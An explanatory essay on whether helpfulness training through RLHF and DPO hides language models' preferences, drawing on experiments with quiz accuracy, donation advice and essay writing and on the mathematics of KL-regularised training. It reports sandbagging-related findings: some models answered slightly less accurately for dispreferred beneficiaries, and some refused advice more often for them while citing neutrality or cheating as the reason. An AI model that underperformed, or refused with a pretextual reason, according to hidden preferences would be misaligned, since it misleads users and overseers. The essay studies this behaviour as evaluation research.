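# Does helpfulness training hide a language model's preferences? The hypothesis and how to test it

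## How helpfulness training works and what it might hide

A large language model produces text by predicting, one short piece at a time, what is likely to come next. To make an assistant, developers train the model further to give answers people find useful. These assistants also answer consistently when asked which of several countries, animals or policies they prefer. It is much less clear whether these preferences affect anything else the models do and, if they do not, whether helpfulness training is the reason.

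A model might rank charity A above charity B whenever a user asks. Another user might then ask it for help with the last question of a quiz, saying he will give the cash prize to charity B. If the ranking influenced the model's behaviour, the model should answer such questions slightly less accurately than when charity A stands to gain. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, ran nearly this test on five models and found either no difference in accuracy or a difference of less than one percentage point. (They do not disclose what kind of entity the models ranked, so the charities are only an illustration.) Results may differ on other tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the money.

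Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for the small differences. Helpfulness training may push the model so strongly towards good answers that a weaker preference against charity B never shows. Or the model may have learned the ranking from text as an association that has little effect on what it does. Which explanation is right matters in practice, because a preference that training only suppresses could reappear wherever the training has less influence.

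### From text prediction to an assistant

In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the piece of text that comes next. The result is a base model, which continues documents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the base model Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. A model presumably learns much of what it knows about charities' reputations at this stage, from what people have written about them.

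Supervised fine-tuning continues training on the same prediction task, but only with examples that pair an instruction with a good reply. Given a question about the capital of France, a base model may continue with a question about the capital of Germany; after supervised fine-tuning, it replies that the capital is Paris. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used roughly 10,000 such examples. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million.

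Fine-tuning of this kind trains a model to imitate particular replies but provides no information about which of two plausible replies is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds that information. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on these choices to give higher scores to the sort of answer that raters tend to pick. The language model then answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

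### The RLHF objective

The quantity that RLHF tries to make as large as possible is the expected reward minus a penalty for change:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the set $D$ of training prompts, and $y$ is an answer. The model under training is $\pi$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. The reward model's score is $r(x,y)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over prompts and the answers that the model writes to them. The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is the model before preference training, usually straight after supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers that $\pi$ writes.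 It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities become more different.

The number β (beta) sets how strongly training penalises that divergence. A high β keeps the trained model close to the reference model, and a lower β allows a larger change. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and unrestrained optimisation tends to produce poor answers that score well.

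The objective has an exact solution, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, state compactly:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Ideally, RLHF produces the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that rises with the reward, though real training only approximates this. The effect is easier to see in log-odds, the logarithm of one answer's probability divided by another's, because this scale doesn't compress differences near 0% and 100%. The reference model's leaning remains as one term in a sum on that scale, and the case for outweighing relies on this.

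### DPO, with one pair followed through

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, does without a separate reward model. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a rater picks one answer over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The exact solution above lets one rewrite each reward in terms of the trained model and the reference model. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers and cancels. What remains is a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

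$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_c$ is the answer the rater chose, $y_r$ is the answer the rater rejected, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$. The average now runs over the preference pairs in the dataset. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any real number into a number between 0 and 1.

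Suppose the prompt is "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" The chosen answer is "Yes, it's more than twice as long," and the rejected answer is "Both are long rivers, and it's hard to say." The reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 2% and the rejected one 4%. (Probabilities of whole answers are usually far smaller, but only the ratios matter.) At the start, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

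After some training, the chosen answer has a probability of 3% and the rejected one 2%. The ratios to the reference model are 1.5 and 0.5, and their logarithms, 0.41 and −0.69, differ by 1.10. This means the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have tripled, from 1:2 to 3:2. If β is 1, the loss has dropped to 0.29. If β is 0.1, the loss has dropped only to 0.64, and the odds would have to grow by a factor of about 59,000, rather than 3, to bring it to 0.29. A low β therefore allows a large change from the reference model.

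The loss measures movement away from the reference model, not which answer the model ends up favouring. If training had stopped with the chosen answer at 2.5% and the rejected one at 3.5%, the loss would have fallen, but the model would still have favoured the evasive reply. Yang and colleagues argue from this that DPO matches RLHF only if the reference model is not too strongly opposed to the preferred answers. The limit they derive is the difference in reward divided by β. Beyond that limit, even the exact solution of the RLHF objective favours the rejected answer, because the penalty for moving away from the reference model outweighs the gain in reward. A strong enough leaning in the reference model can therefore survive preference training, even on the prompts used in training.

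DPO also often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, though it lowers the rejected one more. Lambert reports that researchers suspect this side effect makes behaviour found nowhere in the training data more likely, which would matter for prompts that DPO training does not cover. The practical effect is not well known.

### What counts as helpful

Helpfulness enters the two formulas only through the reward score or the label on the chosen answer, so in practice "helpful" means whatever the raters or the reward model scored higher.

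"Helpful" has been loosely defined since the method began. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mostly let their crowdworkers interpret the word for themselves, and told them to choose the "more helpful and honest (i.e. better)" reply. They collected comparisons for harmlessness separately, from workers who tried to provoke bad replies and then marked the worse one. A reward model trained mainly on one of these datasets did much worse than chance on the other. An assistant's training usually mixes such aims, so whether it rewards a particular refusal, for example, depends on the mixture.

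People now supply a smaller share of the judgments. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods take their labels from a strong language model that rates the outputs of other models. GPT-4, a common choice for this work, is known to favour long answers and answers that resemble its own. Two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained on data with a simpler construction. The chosen answers came from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from a very small model in the same family, Qwen 3 0.6B. In such data, "better" nearly means "more like the large model". If the large model writes warmly about charity A, training could unintentionally pass on that warmth along with the competence. Helpfulness training might therefore create part of the preference that it supposedly hides, which makes a simple comparison of a model before and after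 training hard to interpret.

Many developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answer to, say, a mathematics problem and rewards the model if the answer is correct. This stage pushes towards correct answers whether or not anyone judges them helpful, and Lambert notes that many reasoning models go through it without the divergence penalty. If a model answers quiz questions equally well for either charity, this stage may be part of the reason, and an experiment that varied only RLHF or DPO would miss this effect. From here on, *helpfulness training* means post-training that rewards answers judged useful to the user, usually through RLHF or DPO.

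### Terms for what training might hide

The claim that a model prefers charity A is about how the model answers or acts under stated conditions. Whether the claim is true doesn't depend on whether the model experiences anything.

An *elicited preference* is the ranking a model gives when asked directly. Such rankings can be very regular. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes seven models that chose between pairs of religions, animals, countries and policies. A single ranking per model and domain, fitted to some of the choices, predicted the rest with a mean accuracy of 94.4%. This regularity doesn't show what the model is ranking the options by. Slama and colleagues asked which entity has the most positive impact on the world, while *Value Leakage* contains prompts that ask how much the model would like the user to do some activity, or what it would enjoy on a free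 day. A model could judge that charity A does more good and still have no tendency to work harder on its behalf.

The *preference effect* is the difference in a model's behaviour between tasks that benefit a preferred thing and otherwise identical tasks that benefit a dispreferred one. In the quiz, it is the model's accuracy when charity A gains minus its accuracy when charity B gains.

Suppose the model tends to take less care when charity B gains, but ordinary quiz questions do not bring this out. This would be a *latent disposition*, a tendency that a model has but does not show under ordinary conditions. Anyone who claims that a model has one needs to say under what conditions it would show, because otherwise no result could count against the claim.

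*Outweighing* means that the model is still inclined to be careless when charity B benefits, but a stronger pull towards helpful answers determines its behaviour. Weakening that pull should make the accuracy gap appear. *Erasure* means that the base model or another earlier version had the tendency but training removed it, so weakening the pull does not bring it back. The finished model gets the same quiz scores in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to use a *training-strength series*, a set of copies of one model that differ only in how much helpfulness training they received. Another is to start with an *installed disposition*, a tendency that experimenters deliberately train into a model, such as carelessness whenever charity B benefits. The experimenters then know that the model had the tendency before helpfulness training and can check what happens to it.

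A *learned association* is a link, picked up from text, between a name and good or bad qualities. It shapes a model's answers about the name but does not steer its actions towards outcomes. If the web contains more praise for charity A, the model may name A when asked for a ranking and might recommend A to a donor, without any tendency to answer quiz questions better when A would benefit. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites bias research in which GPT-4o strongly links men with male-dominated jobs in a word-association task but does not systematically favour men when selecting people for those jobs. The paper also raises the possibility that models suppress an association when a decision matters, much as a person might decline to hire an unqualified uncle. A ranking without a matching effect on behaviour could therefore reflect either a weak association or a real leaning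 that something else holds in check.

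## Where model preferences show in behaviour and where they do not

Most of the evidence on whether elicited preferences affect behaviour comes from two experiments in 2026. Slama and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute compared models' preference rankings with the advice they gave, the requests they refused and the accuracy of their work. Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models outcomes from the top or bottom of their rankings as a prize for good writing. In both experiments, the rankings were very consistent. They predicted a model's advice very well but predicted the quality of its work poorly.

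### Rankings and donation advice

Slama and colleagues tested five frontier models from two companies. They identify the models only as Model A to Model E. They also don't disclose the 72 entities, which were all of one kind.

The researchers produced the first ranking by showing a model two entities at a time and asking which has the more positive impact on the world. Each model judged all 2,556 possible pairs five times, and the researchers alternated the order of the names so that a tendency to pick the first one would not distort the result. They converted the choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which players gain points by winning more often than their current rating predicts. Every entity began with the same rating and the researchers updated the ratings only once per round, so an entity's score reflects how many comparisons it won. For the second ranking, each model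 ranked 36 of the entities in a single answer, from most to least good for the world.

The two rankings agreed closely, with a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 for every model, where 1 means the orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. As a check on the method, the models also sorted the names alphabetically, in pairs and in a single list. The two alphabetical orders matched almost perfectly and had almost no correlation with the rankings by impact, so the impact rankings don't come from a tendency to favour names early in the alphabet.

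A simulated user then told each model that he had won 1,000 dollars in the lottery and asked which of two entities he should donate it to. Each model recommended the entities in almost the same order as it had ranked them, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. In another prompt, the user wanted to divide 100,000 dollars among 36 entities, and the correlation between an entity's score and the amount the model assigned to it was between 0.80 and 0.91. Neither prompt told the model to act on its preferences.

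Advice like this could affect where people donate, but it is weak evidence that a preference drives the model's actions. Someone who asks where to donate usually wants to know where the money would do the most good, which is nearly the same question that produced the ranking. The second prompt also included an instruction to give larger amounts to "more useful" entities. A learned association alone could therefore produce the same advice.

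### Refusals to give advice

The models often declined to choose between two recipients. Slama and colleagues repeated each question until the model named one of the two, up to 100 times, and used the number of attempts as a measure of refusal. All five models needed more attempts for recipients that they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. When both recipients in a pair ranked low, the number of attempts rose by more than the sum of the two separate effects. The scores of the two recipients explained only 5% to 31% of the variation in attempts, depending on the model, so much else affected refusals too.

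The models gave general reasons for refusing. Model B cited neutrality in 92% of its refusals, while Models C, D and E mostly called the donation a personal decision. Neutrality made up a larger share of the reasons given for low-ranked entities, and personal choice a larger share for high-ranked ones. A user can't tell from such a reply that the model would have been more likely to answer if asked about different recipients.

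### Accuracy on quiz questions

To measure task performance, Slama and colleagues used BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, each with a passage to answer from. As in the charity example, the user needs help with the last question of a competition and will donate the prize, here $1,000, to a named entity. Only the entity's name changes between conditions. Each model answered 9,427 questions for each of the 72 entities.

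An early version of the experiment failed because the models refused so often. The refusals also seemed to depend on the entity, which made the accuracy of the remaining answers impossible to interpret. The researchers then added a prefill, which is text that begins the model's answer for it and makes a refusal less likely. The models then gave valid answers in more than 98% of the quiz trials. The accuracy results therefore describe how well a model answers when it answers, and they leave out any preference that would have shown as a refusal.

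The table gives the correlations for each model. In the accuracy columns, a positive number means the model answered more accurately when an entity it ranked high would benefit. In the refusal columns, a positive number means the model refused more often when the entity ranked low.

| Model | Donation choices | Donation refusals | Quiz accuracy (9,427 questions) | Quiz accuracy (3,270 other questions) | Quiz refusals |
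|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.21 | none occurred |
| B | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.38 | none occurred |
| C | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.24 | −0.29 | −0.54 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.10 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

On both sets of questions, Models B and C answered more accurately for entities they preferred. Model D showed the reverse on both sets, though its correlations were weaker. Models A and E showed no reliable relationship between preference and accuracy. The researchers had decided before the experiment that an effect in two of the five models would count as weak evidence.

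Model C's accuracy rose only from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The correlation of 0.64 measures how regularly accuracy rises with rank, not by how much, and with thousands of questions per entity even a tiny rise can be regular. On the smaller set of questions, Models B and C also did better with any entity in the prompt than with none, so the mention of a donation may have affected their accuracy more than who would receive it.

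Slama and colleagues later published the study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Their revised abstract on the Institute's website has the same findings as the February abstract, but they add that the accuracy differences were under one percentage point. In February, they presented preference-driven behaviour as a possible precondition for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) and asked whether models meet it. They keep this motivation in the revised abstract but add that the experiments did not directly measure sandbagging.

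### Refusals in the quiz, and an odd model

Slama and colleagues also ran 500 of the quiz questions without the prefill, to see when models would refuse. Models A and B never refused. Model C refused more often when a low-ranked entity would receive the prize, as it had with donation advice.

When users asked for help in a competition, Model C sometimes refused on the grounds that the help might be cheating. It gave this reason more often when the recipient of the money ranked low, although the reason applies equally whoever receives the money. Model E sometimes replied that it did not support the recipient, almost only for the entities at the bottom of its ranking.

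Model D's results are harder to explain. The model more often refused to give donation advice for entities it ranked low, but in the quiz it refused more often, and answered slightly less accurately, for entities it ranked high. If the ranking measured how strongly the model is inclined to benefit each entity, it should also have refused less often and answered more accurately in the quiz for entities it ranked high. Some other property of the names may have affected its quiz answers.

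The design can't rule this out for the other models either. The researchers varied which name appeared in the prompt but not how much a model preferred the entity behind it, so they can attribute a difference in accuracy to the name but not to the preference. Famous entities, for example, might rank high and also appear in contexts that improve a model's answers. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations and suggest experiments that change the preference itself. One way is to use steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a tendency.

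### Longer tasks with tools

Quiz questions take one word to answer, which leaves little room for effort to vary. Slama and colleagues therefore tested models as agents on two sets of tasks that involved several steps, web search and a command line. They took 53 tasks from the easiest level of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, where tasks need fewer than five steps. Another 16 came from Cybench, a collection of security exercises. They chose easy versions that the models usually solved in pilot runs.

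Because such runs are expensive, each model worked only for its five most preferred and five least preferred entities. There were five runs for each combination of task and entity, for a total of 2,650 runs per model on GAIA and 800 on Cybench. No model did significantly better on either benchmark when working for the entities it preferred.

These results are weak evidence about small effects. When Slama and colleagues reanalysed the quiz data using only the same ten entities, the accuracy difference remained significant for Model C alone. An effect on the agentic tasks as small as Model B's in the quiz could easily have gone unnoticed, so they advise caution.

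### Writing for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman first looked for tasks on which models can do better when the prompt gives them a reason to. A strongly worded prompt telling the model it was competing for a prestigious international award did not raise scores on standard tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics or programming. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, the models apparently do their best on such tests by default. If the same is true of BoolQ, a preferred entity was unlikely to raise a model's accuracy there, though a dispreferred one could still have lowered it.

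Writing was more flexible. In the main experiment, Zhou and Ackerman used persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese into English. They tested seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

Each model first chose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or enacting a policy. The researchers then fitted a number, called a utility, to each outcome. The larger the gap between two outcomes' utilities, the more likely the model is to choose the higher one. Many of the rankings are unsurprising. The models almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer, and they ranked humans above cockroaches. They also valued people from sub-Saharan African countries well above people from Western Europe, which developers presumably did not intend.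 Such a ranking would matter a great deal if it affected how well a model works for different people.

The researchers then gave the model two nearly identical prompts. For example, both might announce an essay competition on replacing street parking with bike lanes and promise that a sponsor will fund a certain outcome if the model's essay wins. The promised outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three smaller language models compared the two essays in both orders without seeing the promised outcomes. They could pick a winner or declare a tie, and the majority decided.

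If preferences worked as incentives, the text written for the preferred outcome should have won clearly more than half of the decided comparisons. It won 51.2%, which is indistinguishable from chance.

| Difference between the two prompts | Text whose wins are counted | Share won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | written for the high-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
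| With or without an appeal for more effort | written after the appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | written as a "world-class" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or none | written for the harmful outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome also gave no clear advantage in any of the 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks. Of the four tasks, grant abstracts came closest, at 53.8%, but the interval still includes 50%. Abstracts for preferred outcomes were also about five words longer on average, but that difference is no longer significant after correcting for the number of features the researchers measured.

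### Whether the writing experiment could have detected an effect

A result at chance level could mean the judges cannot tell better writing from worse. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by comparing two prompts that promised money for a children's hospital, only one of which contained an appeal for effort beginning "Do not produce a default or merely adequate essay." The judges preferred the text written after the appeal in 76.8% of decided comparisons, with a clear advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations.

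Part of this advantage may come from length, since the appeal made the failure reports about 66 words longer and the judges tended to favour longer texts. But another language model, comparing the texts on specific qualities, found deeper arguments in the essays and more concrete recommendations in the failure reports even after the researchers controlled for length. None of these qualities differed reliably between texts for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes.

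The judges also declared many ties. Only 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs in the main comparison had a winner, and the percentages describe only those pairs. The researchers also left out ties when they tested the appeal for effort, so ties don't explain why that appeal worked and the preferred outcomes did not. The preferred outcomes could still have a small effect, since the interval extends to a share of 53.6%, but that is well below the share for even the word "world-class".

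Another possibility is that the models ignored the sentence about the sponsor, since the prompts told them to concentrate on the topic. To check this, the researchers promised funding for plainly harmful projects, such as weapons that target particular ethnic groups, and compared the results with those from prompts that promised nothing. With refusals removed, the text for the harmful projects won only 40.5% of decided comparisons, and only 29.9% for grant abstracts, so the models had not ignored the sponsor's promise.

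However, Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful projects because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, not because the models ranked them low, so the drop in quality may come from safety training. The essays for harmful projects were about 15 words shorter, and the abstracts about 20 words shorter. Similarly, *model organisms of sandbagging in the wild* reports that signs of a user's bad intentions made answers to medical questions less detailed but no less correct, though the effects were small and inconsistent.

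A ceiling effect, where the models already write as well as they can for every outcome, does not explain why their writing was no better for preferred outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by comparing texts for high-ranked outcomes with texts from the children's hospital prompt without the appeal. The high-ranked outcomes won 48.6% of comparisons. Texts written with the appeal easily beat those same hospital texts, so the models had plenty of room to write better for the preferred outcomes but did not.

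Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable increase in the preferred side's advantage as the gap in utility between the two outcomes grew, although the largest gaps were more than ten times the smallest. An increase would be expected if the preferences had been too weak to affect the writing. In the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps, the preferred side did win 57.3% of the time. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* traces this excess to policies that the models ranked very low, for which they seem to have written worse. Most of the models ranked a nationwide ban on abortion near the bottom, for example, and they may react to such policies much as they did to the harmful projects. High-ranked policies brought no improvement over a prompt that mentioned no outcome.

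For most of the experiment, the models could not reason before writing. When the researchers repeated the essay task with reasoning switched on, the preferred outcomes still made no difference.

A reader of the post objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* replies that the harmful projects appeared in the same fictional competition and still changed the writing. Two other language models checked the written reasoning and rarely found any suspicion that the competition was fake. A model might still treat the scenario as fictional without writing this down, but that would explain the results only if it did so for the pandas and not for the weapons.

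### The pattern to be explained

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found in *Motivation in Large Language Models* that models did better work on tasks for which they reported more motivation, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.41. But the tasks differed, so the models may simply have reported more motivation for tasks they do well. The quiz and the writing competition avoid this problem because the task stays the same and only the beneficiary changes.

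Both experiments leave gaps where a preference might still affect behaviour. Slama and colleagues deliberately kept reasoning to a minimum, so a preference that works through reasoning had little chance to appear in the quiz. The reasoning check by Zhou and Ackerman covers only essays, and they left out the most capable models because of the cost. Agentic tasks have the least evidence, although a model that takes many steps has more chances to be careless or stop early than one that answers true or false.

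In the two experiments, preferences predicted behaviour best when the request resembled the question that produced the ranking. All five models tested by Slama and colleagues recommended the recipients they ranked high and were slower to give advice about those they ranked low. When the recipients would only benefit from the work, two models were more accurate for those they ranked higher, but by less than a percentage point, and a third was less accurate for them. In the writing tasks, preferences had no reliable effect on quality. An explanation also has to account for a hint from those tasks that models may write worse for outcomes they rank very low, even though the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not make them write better.

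## The argument that helpfulness training outweighs preferences

Slama and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training may hide a preference about who benefits from a task. Their quiz may have strengthened this effect, because every prompt framed the question as a user's request for help. They also speculate that complex tasks elicit helpfulness more strongly than simple ones.

The argument has four premises:

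- The model has a leaning that affects its work, such as a tendency to take less care when charity B gains.
- Helpfulness training adds a strong pull towards good answers.
- On tasks done for a user, the pull is much larger than the leaning, so the leaning makes almost no visible difference.
- Training leaves the leaning in place, so it could reappear where the pull is weaker. Slama and colleagues suggest ambiguous contexts and models with weaker helpfulness training.

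The mathematics of RLHF supports part of this. If training worked perfectly, a leaning in the reference model would survive it at full strength.

### Why ideal training preserves a leaning

RLHF maximises the reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best probabilities for a single prompt. Suppose one raises the probability of an answer very slightly and records how much the objective changes. At the maximum, this change must be the same for every answer, because otherwise moving a little probability from one answer to another would improve the objective. In symbols, for some number $\lambda$ that does not depend on the answer,

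$$r(x,y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Rearranging gives

$$\log\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}+c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends on the prompt but not on the answer. If one writes this equation for two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and subtracts one from the other, $c(x)$ disappears:

$$\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y_2\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

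The trained model's log-odds between two answers equal the reference model's log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by β. Training therefore adds a reward term without changing the reference model's term.

In the quiz, let $y_1$ be the correct answer and $y_2$ the wrong one. The reference model's log-odds of $y_1$ over $y_2$ may be higher when the prompt names charity A than when it names charity B. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, training adds the same amount to the log-odds in both cases, so the difference between them stays the same.

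The reward could depend on the charity without changing this. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, prove that adding to the reward an amount that depends only on the prompt does not change the optimal model. A reward model that marked down every answer to a prompt about charity B by the same amount would therefore not change the accuracy gap. To close the gap, it would have to reward correct answers over wrong ones by a larger margin when charity B gains.

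When two answers earn the same reward, the added term is zero, so an ideally trained model favors one over the other exactly as much as the reference model does. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that lowering β does not change this. Suppose a user asks for an example of a well-run charity, and the reward model scores charities A and B equally. If the reference model names A three times as often as B, the ideally trained model will too, however low β is. The researchers consider this a defect because developers often want varied answers, and they propose adjusting the rewards to correct it.

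Donation advice may be such a case, since raters often have little reason to score one recommendation above the other. The rankings predicted the models' choices in donation advice almost perfectly. But a learned association would produce the same advice, so this result doesn't favour either explanation.

### How a leaning of constant size becomes hard to see

Suppose the reference model's log-odds of answering a quiz question correctly are 1 (73% accuracy) when the prompt names no charity. The leaning adds 0.3 when charity A gains and subtracts 0.3 when charity B gains. The table shows what happens when training adds 2 or 4 to the log-odds for both charities.

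| Added by training | Accuracy when A gains | Accuracy when B gains | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.6% | 66.8% | 11.8 points |
| 2 | 96.4% | 93.7% | 2.7 points |
| 4 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.4 points |

In every row, the odds of a correct answer are 1.8 times as high when charity A gains. The gap in accuracy shrinks only because a model that is nearly always right has little room to do better or worse. If the reward for a correct answer exceeds the reward for a wrong one by 0.2, a β of 0.1 adds 2 to the log-odds and a β of 0.05 adds 4. Halving β would therefore raise the number of questions needed to detect the gap from perhaps a few hundred to thousands.

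Accuracy on BoolQ was also high, and the gaps were also less than a percentage point, but the accuracy was too low for this explanation to work in its simplest form. Model C was right about 89% of the time. At that accuracy, a leaning as large as the one in the example would have produced a gap of nearly six points, but Model C's results for its most and least preferred entities differed by only about 0.06 in log-odds, a tenth of the difference in the example. If every question were equally hard, Model C's leaning must have been small before preference training too, or training must have done more than add a constant.

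But the questions are not equally hard, and an average can conceal this. Suppose a model has log-odds of 5 on about nine-tenths of the questions and −5 on the rest, so it is almost certain of every answer but sometimes wrong. Its accuracy would be about 89%, and the leaning from the example would produce a gap of only 0.4 points. Accuracy alone can't distinguish a large leaning hidden this way from a very small one.

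The argument fits the writing competition less well, because essays have no obvious equivalent of 100% accuracy. Suppose the quality of a model's essays follows a bell curve, with a slightly higher average when charity A gains, and the reward rises in proportion to quality. Ideal training then raises the average by the same amount whether or not charity A gains, so the gap stays the same. The gap shrinks only if training also narrows the spread of quality.

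Training can narrow the range of a model's answers. GX-Chen and colleagues note that differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so that with a β of 0.001 the ideal model gives practically all the probability to a single answer. A model that writes almost the same essay every time has little room to write a worse one for charity B. However, the models in the competition wrote noticeably better after an appeal for effort, so the quality of their writing could still change with the prompt. A defender of the argument would have to say that training rewards doing what the user asks, including trying harder, but doesn't reward trying harder for pandas. That may well be true, but it also makes it less likely that the models had a strong inclination to work for pandas in the first place.

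### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the best possible result for each prompt separately. Real training adjusts one set of parameters that the model uses for all prompts, and it stops after a limited number of steps. Practice on ordinary questions could weaken whatever links charity B to careless work, even if no training prompt mentioned a charity, or it could leave the link intact. The formula can't be used to predict behavior on prompts that training didn't cover, and quiz questions with a donation attached are probably rare in training data.

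The penalty for divergence may also work differently from what β suggests. Nobody can calculate the divergence exactly, because too many answers are possible, so training programs estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of including such an estimate. Only one changes the model, on average, in the intended direction. In another, the penalty's average effect is zero, so in theory a high β should be no different from having no penalty. The version popularised by GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, does not optimise the intended objective either.

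When Shah and colleagues trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, training with the GRPO version was stable despite this error. The version with the correct average direction was also stable and led to better performance. Training was often unstable with the version whose penalty averages zero, and it collapsed with a fourth version.

If the penalty has no effect, the objective no longer depends on the reference model's log-odds. Every mixture of equally rewarded answers then scores the same, so whether the old leaning survives depends on the path training takes. Many reasoning models go through reinforcement learning without the penalty. A leaning might well survive in them, but the derivation gives no reason to expect it.

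The way DPO weights training pairs could help a leaning survive. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair affects the model in proportion to a weight, which starts at one half and falls as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. In the earlier Danube example, with β set to 1, the weight has fallen to a quarter by the time the odds have tripled. Training eases off once the chosen answer has gained enough relative to the reference model, even if some of the original leaning against it remains.

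### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss does not directly constrain any answer outside the pair of chosen and rejected answers. When training makes both less likely, other answers must become more likely, including some that nobody intended to encourage. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where the chosen answers become less likely even though the loss is falling.

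"Unintentional Unalignment" demonstrated this effect, called likelihood displacement, with prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. Each model was given a short round of supervised fine-tuning on the desired replies, then trained by direct preference optimization (DPO) on a single prompt with one-word answers. In one case, the chosen answer was "No" and the rejected one was "Never". During DPO training, the probability that OLMo-1B, a small open model, gave to "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

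Similarly, when they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, while "No" and "Never" gained.

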